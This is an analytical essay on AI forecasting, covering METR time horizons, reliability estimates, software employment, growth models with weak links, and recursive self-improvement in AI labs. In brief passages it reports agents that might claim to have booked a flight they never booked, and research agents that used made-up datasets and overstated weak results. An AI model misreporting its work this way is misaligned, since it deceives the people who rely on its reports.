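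The highest published time horizon is at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR added it in May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR can estimate a longer horizon only by extending the fitted curve beyond the length of its tasks, and it has few failures to fit the curve to when a model solves most of the longest ones. Even the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

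The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

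*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

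### From half the time to 99% of the time

Few employers would hand unsupervised work to a system that fails half the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If T is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

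2^(−t/T)

An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work then has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

With T at 16 hours, the formula gives a horizon of about 5.2 hours at 80% success and 14 minutes at 99%. To complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 552 hours. Getting there from 16 hours would take slightly more than five doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months and three years at the older rate of one every seven months.

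METR also publishes 80% horizons, which can be used to check the formula. The older values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's paper, and the values for the next three models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | 80% horizon from Ord's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 1 h 35 min |
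| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 1 h 06 min | 1 h 54 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 1 h 10 min | 3 h 52 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | 5 h 09 min |

The formula is too optimistic every time. Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that agents are more likely to fail early in a task than later. For a given 50% horizon, they therefore do worse on short tasks than the formula predicts. Hamilton's version raises t/T to a power of about 0.6, which cuts the 99% horizon from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds and lengthens the wait for eight-hour tasks at 99% from 20 months to about 37. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through the two measured values for Mythos Preview, gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes and a wait of about 27 months. Ord warns that the data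 cannot show which curve is right, although the curves' estimates of the 99% horizon can differ twentyfold.

This disagreement affects the date less than one might expect. Under steady doubling, even a twentyfold error shifts the date by only about 17 months. If the trend holds, unreliability would delay dependable work on tasks like METR's by two or three years.

The calculation assumes that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which nobody has measured. METR expects the two to grow at similar rates because its 50% and 80% trends are similar. It does not report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks and the results would be very sensitive to broken ones. If a test marks correct answers wrong on even 2% of its problems, no model can demonstrate 99% reliability on it without inside knowledge of the test.

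Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them 2 minutes. Dividing a half-hour job into small pieces may therefore do little to make an agent dependable. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying the tasks it always fails will not help, because it probably lacks a particular ability they require.

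The most serious doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that horizons in real work are far shorter. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend suggests. Four months is a short period, and staff may give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. But Naam's evidence concerns the rate of growth, and a slower rate would lengthen the delay much more than a poor choice of curve would.

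There is also some evidence on the other side. METR found similar exponential trends on tests in other fields, though from very different starting levels. If horizons double every four months, a field whose horizons are a hundred times shorter would be a little over two years behind. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues accept in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (May 2026) that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. The case for a mere delay is therefore fairly good in programming but unproven in most office work.

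### The flight to Paris

AI is on course to outscore the best humans on the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, as the joint statement predicted it might. Even on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation's like-for-like score for the best model rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. But the audits make the prediction harder to judge, because developers may retire a faulty test before any model outscores people on it.

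The statement allows that AI might still fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029, and it means a worse failure than choosing a departure time the traveller dislikes. It compares AI with a travel agent, who would never book London by accident, whereas an AI agent might get lost in a website, fail to book anything and then claim that it had.

This prediction cannot be clearly proved wrong, because the people who made it would not be surprised by success either. The closest evidence comes from τ-bench, where the newest agents still sometimes charge or refund the wrong amount. If agents were as good with websites as Mythos Preview is with METR's software tasks, Ord's original formula would give them a 99% chance of completing a 15-minute booking. Hamilton's version gives 94%, or one failure in about 18 bookings, which is too many for a travel agency. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think developers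 will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

### Will AI replace software engineers?

Programmers have adopted AI unusually quickly, and few regulations limit their use of it. If better models lead to mass layoffs anywhere, the layoffs should come first in software. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026) that such layoffs have not happened and will not.

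Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three stages. Engineers decide what to build, write the program, and then test it, integrate it and take responsibility for the result. AI has shortened the middle stage, but studies find that developers spend only between 9% and 61% of their time writing code. This would explain why, in a study of 100,000 developers, AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect cheaper software to increase demand for it, and therefore for the people who make it.

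Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on layoffs comes partly from New York State, which in March 2025 began asking companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. In the first full year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none said it was. By late May 2026 one company had said so, and its cuts covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked into several layoffs that the press had linked to AI and found other explanations. Snap's cuts, for example, followed pressure from an activist investor.

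Layoff notices are a weak test, however, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring. The best employment evidence against them comes from a study they cite by economists at the Federal Reserve. The economists estimate that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over ten years, that would leave roughly a quarter fewer engineers than without AI. The study leaves out the self-employed, so the true effect may be smaller. The estimated slowdown is well short of replacement, but so far it also counts against the hope that AI will raise demand for engineers.

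A METR study of Anthropic challenges the sandwich model more directly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If coding takes at most 61% of an engineer's time, eliminating it would make the engineer at most 2.6 times as productive. A twelvefold gain would mean that AI had removed more than 90% of the job, including much of the deciding and delivering. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. But the staff's estimate had doubled within months, and under the sandwich model, such gains should level off.

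Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why people will keep checking what AI produces. Today's systems are too unreliable for companies to release important software without testing and understanding it, and societies can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, the first reason will weaken within a few years, and the forecast will depend mostly on accountability. Companies under competitive pressure may prefer to check less. Narayanan and Kapoor regard badly supervised coding agents as shocking exceptions, but they also say that the lack of data on such use in high-stakes work is among the most critical gaps in knowledge about AI.

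## How unautomated work limits economic growth

Checking AI-written code is what economists call a bottleneck or "weak link", a task that does not speed up and so holds back everything that depends on it. Many economists expect AI to raise growth only modestly because so much work of this kind will remain. Their case depends on how much such work there is and whether some of it will always need people.

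### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, by which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's size. Productivity here means output relative to all the labour and capital that produce it. AI's contribution is then:

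share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimates that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6% of all tasks. In the experiments he draws on, AI saves an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total cost of the affected tasks would fall by 14.4%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the April 2024 draft, quotes a gain of 0.71%, or less than 0.55% once Acemoglu allowed for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

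Three of the four inputs describe AI as it was in 2024 or earlier. The 20% comes from ratings of what language models of GPT-4's generation could help with, the 23% from a study of the cost of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with early AI assistants in writing and customer service. The fourth input, labour's share of costs, doesn't depend on how good AI is. If firms used AI for all of the 20% and saved twice as much on each task, the same formula would give nearly 6%, about nine times the original estimate. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his rate.

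*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out the most important channels, especially research. It argues that if AI made research more productive, even fairly mild changes could double the rate of productivity growth. This is a fair criticism of the estimate as a forecast, because the formula measures what firms save on work they already do and omits inventions that nobody would have made without AI. Acemoglu's 0.66% is reasonable as an estimate of how much the AI of 2024 would add by making existing work cheaper.

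### When most tasks are free

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small savings. When tasks depend on one another, a task that gets cheaper takes up less and less of total spending, so further savings on it matter less. Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (Σ aᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is how much of task i people or machines do, and aᵢ is the weight of that task, where the weights add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

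When σ is 0.5, 1/Y is the average of 1/Yᵢ over all tasks. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, each done by a tenth of the workforce and each with an output of 1, so that total output is also 1. If machines then do nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, the terms for those nine tasks fall to zero. That makes 1/Y equal to 0.1, so total output rises 10-fold. This assumes that workers all stay in their old tasks, even the nine tenths who no longer add anything. If those workers move to the tenth task and do it as well as the people already there, its output rises to 10. Then 1/Y is a tenth of a tenth, or 0.01, and total output rises 100-fold.

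More generally, if a share s of tasks becomes free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay in their current tasks. If workers move from the free tasks to the remaining ones, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−s).

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, people stay | σ = 0.5, people move | σ = 0.3, people stay | σ = 0.3, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 1.3× | 2.7× |
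| 90% | 10× | 100× | 2.7× | 27× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | 7.2× | 720× |

Bottlenecks therefore limit the gain, but the limit can be very high. They limit the level of output and not directly its growth rate, so the effect on growth depends on how long the rise takes. A 10-fold rise adds about 4.7% a year over fifty years and 26% a year over ten. If no tasks are left that only people can do, 1−s is zero and the limit disappears from the formula. Machines, energy and raw materials, which this simple version ignores, would then limit output.

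The gains depend heavily on whether people can move to other work. A translator cannot become an electrician in a month, so the early gains should be closer to those in the columns where people stay. Narayanan is optimistic about where people will go. Presenting the Knight First Amendment Institute essay at the World Bank, he recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people in 2016 to stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, although apparently no one has identified an ability in which radiologists beat AI. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If most work comes to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, as he expects, people who lose their old tasks will have new ones to move to. But this is also cognitive work, and AI may get better at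 it too.

### Weak links and explosive growth

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to how seriously economists take weak links. He cites a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, who set σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and they calculate that automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than 2%. They put all the cognitive work a person can do at a computer at a third of output, and calculate that if AI did all of it, output would rise by less than a fifth.

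That small number is based on the assumption that the people whose work AI has taken over add nothing elsewhere. If they moved into the remaining human tasks, doubling the workforce there, and did them equally well, the same formula would give a rise of nearly half. This is still modest for a machine that can do all office work, because the economy would also need more machinery and buildings.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from giving more tasks to machines, which improve quickly, rather than from using better machines on the same tasks. The 87% figure is less certain than it looks, because they relied on ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic".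 They also estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If AI makes machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite incomes appear because the model leaves out limits such as land and energy, but the direction of the result is still informative. They warn that their numbers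 are preliminary.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask what happens once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They define explosive growth as world output in one year exceeding its previous peak by more than 30%. At present, businesses can use their profits to buy more machines but not to produce more people. If AI worked as well as a person, they could also use their profits to add AI workers. More workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers and for research that makes all of them more productive.

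In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, output is A·K^β, where A is the level of technology and K includes AI workers as well as machines. Growth keeps accelerating if β plus the return on research is greater than 1. They take a return of about 0.32 from a study of the American economy, so β has to be only slightly above 0.68. This means that doubling all machines and AI workers would have to raise output by just over 60%, before counting any new ideas. They consider this a weak requirement, so they think standard growth theory favours explosive growth if AI can do essentially all the work.

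Their second argument doesn't depend on new ideas. At 2023 prices, they estimate that enough computing to match a human brain costs about $15,000 per worker. Investing about 20% of output, a normal rate for a Western country, would then be enough for 30% growth. But if computing cost ten times more, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. The estimate also assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain. Their third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years could cause a surge in output, even if the surge later faded.

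Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine counterarguments, including regulation and bottlenecks, and found none decisive. They complain that many people who appeal to bottlenecks never calculate how much growth a bottleneck would permit. Jones and Tonetti have since done that calculation, and their model also produces explosive growth if machines take over every task. The two pairs of researchers therefore disagree more about how soon machines will take over the last human tasks than about economics. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mostly because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

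Some people who believe explosive growth will happen still expect it to take a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, would happen by the end of the century, and they cautioned against much confidence in that figure. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. He sees no existing trend that would get AI there in two or three years. He doubts that AI could set off runaway progress by improving its software alone, and he expects AI agents to have great trouble with abilities that come easily to people, such as moving around and handling objects.

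According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median forecast for American growth above 5% a year was between 2055 and 2060, at least ten years after his date for remote work. Weak links would lead one to expect such a delay. But he has also brought his forecast for remote work forward. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, he gave a median of 40 years until AI could do 99% of remote jobs.

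### Bottlenecks in software

Software offers the best direct evidence on weak links, because programmers' tools record each stage of the work. The study of 100,000 developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The researchers combined public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people privately used AI.

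Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. From the difference between these increases, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. They also found a broad increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise.

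This is good evidence that bottlenecks exist in software today, but the elasticity may change over time. Companies can reorganise over several years in ways they cannot within months, and this usually makes it easier to replace one input with another. Each release may also contain more than it used to. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly.

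*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company as it tried to remove the bottleneck. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it is added. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase.

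Some of this increase would have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they took up AI with coworkers whose use did not change in the same months, and their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, too uncertain to rule out no effect, though they argue that these methods understate gains that grow with use. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, since it paid for unlimited AI use. Even there, the gain was small and statistically uncertain in code dating from before 2022.

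Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests as before. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Yet developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. These are crude measures of quality that would miss slow damage to a program. Still, the company treated human review as something it could reduce, whereas the weak-link argument depends on the scarce human step staying in place. If quality holds up, at least part of this bottleneck was human review that the company did out of habit.

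### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records cover far more of the economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly data from the payroll company ADP on a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. It found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

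Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, a gap that was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more, and was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. Young workers may be more affected because AI has learned what textbooks teach but not what people pick up from years of practice.

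Critics doubt that AI caused the gap. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or adjust for exposure to interest rates. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, that some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller effect. The Stanford institute SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. That is suspiciously early, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early warning signs and make no causal claim. AI has probably contributed to the gap, but nobody knows how much of the 19% it explains.

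### The figures before a fast transition

Average growth and unemployment below 5% fit the normal-technology view, as Thompson argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), but they would also fit the years before a fast transition. In the table above, with σ at 0.3 and workers staying in their current tasks, automating the first half of all tasks at no cost raises output by about 35%. Spread over twenty years, that is 1.5% a year, noticeable but hardly explosive. The largest gains come at the end, when the last few tasks are automated.

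Growth figures are also indistinguishable for the next 75 years in two futures that Jones and Tonetti simulate by continuing past patterns. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In the other, 3% of tasks always need people and growth ends up very slow. National accounts are somewhat more useful for ruling out a fast transition that is already under way. The simulation based on the computer industry begins with growth of 4.2% a year, so if growth is still average, the economy is not yet on that path, though it could join it later.

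Measures of separate stages of work should give earlier signs. If weak links persist, releases will keep lagging far behind commits as models improve, and companies that cut human review will eventually see more faults and bring it back. Before a fast transition, releases should start to catch up, and the employment gap should spread from workers in their early twenties to experienced ones. So far, releases still lag behind commits and older workers' employment is stable, which favours the slow view, while the company that handed its reviews to AI offers some support for the fast one. All of these figures describe people working with the models of the past few years, so they would give little warning of a new model that could do the remaining human steps.

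## Whether AI research can speed itself up

The company that built a model able to do the remaining human steps would probably be the first to use it. The delays that slow the adoption of AI in hospitals and air traffic control hardly apply to AI laboratories, which can also use a model before they release it. If AI sped up its own development in these laboratories, its abilities could grow very quickly while the rest of the economy still looked normal.

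The AI Futures Project calls this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, the key point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025, Alexander and his colleagues expected the loop to begin within two to ten years. They thought it would end with models so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

### How the loop works

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop with four steps:

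1. Researchers find a better training method, so the company needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
2. The company combines the better method with its computing power to train a more capable model.
3. The new model does part of the research, such as writing code, running experiments or suggesting what to try.
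4. The extra research effort produces the next improvement sooner, and the loop starts again.

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work, which limits how much AI research can speed itself up. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, firms have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady.

Progress could slow down even if AI did all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the feedback loop hits a bottleneck. They ask instead whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no staff or computing power.

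### The growth condition

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, then, leaving out a constant:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The returns exponent, λ, measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how much harder new ideas become as A rises. If AI does all the research and effort grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β. The table sets β at 1 and assumes the first doubling takes a year.

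| Returns exponent λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until A has risen about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 30 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 0.81 times as long | 4 years 8 months |

With λ at 1.3, the doublings shorten so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite after about five years and four months. Physical limits would stop this before then, but perhaps only after an enormous gain. A modest difference in λ could therefore lead to very different outcomes for two companies that had both fully automated their research.

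We cannot distinguish these cases with the available data. Which one holds depends on the ratio of λ to β, which one can estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1, on the boundary. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If effort still tripled, the ratio would be about 2.1.

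### Scarce computing power for experiments

Researchers test most of their ideas by training models. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. Better AI researchers would give the company more ideas but no more chips to test them on.

Suppose that AI labour and experiments contribute equally to research effort, and that the computing power for experiments is fixed. Doubling the labour then raises effort by only 41%, which halves the returns exponent. If the exponent was 1.3, it becomes 0.65, and each doubling takes 1.27 times as long as the last instead of 0.81 times. With that starting exponent, progress keeps accelerating only if labour accounts for at least 77% of the contribution. If experiments are a strict weak link, in the sense economists use for the whole economy, research effort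 eventually stops rising. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive.

In practice, total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in money to buy more. This second loop could sustain acceleration even where the software loop alone could not. But it depends on chip factories and paying customers, so it should be slower.

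New methods may also need larger training runs before they bring much benefit. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. AI researchers might then invent methods faster than their company could carry out training runs large enough to use them.

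The loop could also produce a burst of progress that soon fades. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves, and further work on the free process saves nothing more. Some processes also have little room to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model.

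For similar reasons, acceleration might be confined to a narrow set of abilities. The loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. A company's model could make astonishing progress in programming and mathematics but remain mediocre at running a business. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, and Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecasts could still hold if it happened. But Cunningham and colleagues also note that a narrow system might discover a way to learn from very little data, which would quickly spread the gains to other work.

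### External limits and continuous growth

Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned self-improvement in their original essay because they did not think their argument depended on it. In their guide, they write that they think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement and faced many more basic research problems than they had realised.

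Narayanan and Kapoor also expect limits on how fast AI research can advance. Researchers cluster around popular ideas, and the transformer has dominated for most of a decade despite well-known weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If AI mainly increases the number of papers, it could make this worse. But people cluster partly because they cannot read everything, and an AI system can read far more. It is unclear whether it would also be more likely to pursue unfashionable ideas, since it learned from the same literature.

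In the joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a lack of real-world data to hold back self-improvement. Alexander replies that the need for so much data is a weakness of current algorithms. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so driving doesn't inherently require decades of data. He expects AI to become more efficient at learning as it improves in other ways.

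This answer works well for driving but less well for drug testing or economic policy, where even a perfect learner has to wait for results. AI research is closer to driving, because its experiments run on computers and often have measurable results. The need for real-world feedback is therefore a weak reason to expect the loop to fail inside a laboratory, but a much stronger reason to expect delays when its products are used outside. Alexander thinks a superintelligence could shorten those delays, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That assumes that the loop has already succeeded and that institutions would yield to its influence.

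Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that automation will increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees but doesn't find this reassuring. He writes that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, and "you still wouldn't want to ski down it." The growth formula supports his point. Even when λ is 1.3, progress never jumps; each doubling takes only somewhat less time than the last, and the early ones would be easy to mistake for ordinary progress.

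Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. This concession is hard to apply because they don't define what would count as achieving it. If a technology need only contribute to its own improvement, the loosest definition, AI has already achieved it. The strictest definition requires AI to do all the research, but METR warned Anthropic in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that research could accelerate substantially before that point. Self-sustaining acceleration seems the most useful test. The concession also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor aren't certain external bottlenecks would hold, since otherwise self-improvement would give them no reason to doubt their thesis.

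### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of research automation, which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

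This is a very rapid change, but the index measures who does the work, and the effect on speed could be much smaller. If the 26% refers to working time, and AI reduced that time to zero without speeding up anything else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At that point, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The company compiled the index itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced.

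Human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company places itself in a scenario where efficiency keeps improving but people still set the direction. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it has seen no sign of one.

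OpenAI has made similar claims. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, the company announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In July, OpenAI had reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Since the computing has other uses, this is good evidence that its researchers value the help, but it does not measure how much the help adds to their output.

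OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the company's 81-page safety document for the model did not mention this.

### Giving AI a research project

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its advantages are that the agent cannot find the answer online and the graders know the question thoroughly.

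The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their credit unspent. Their own AI review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, and they responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the authors tried on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

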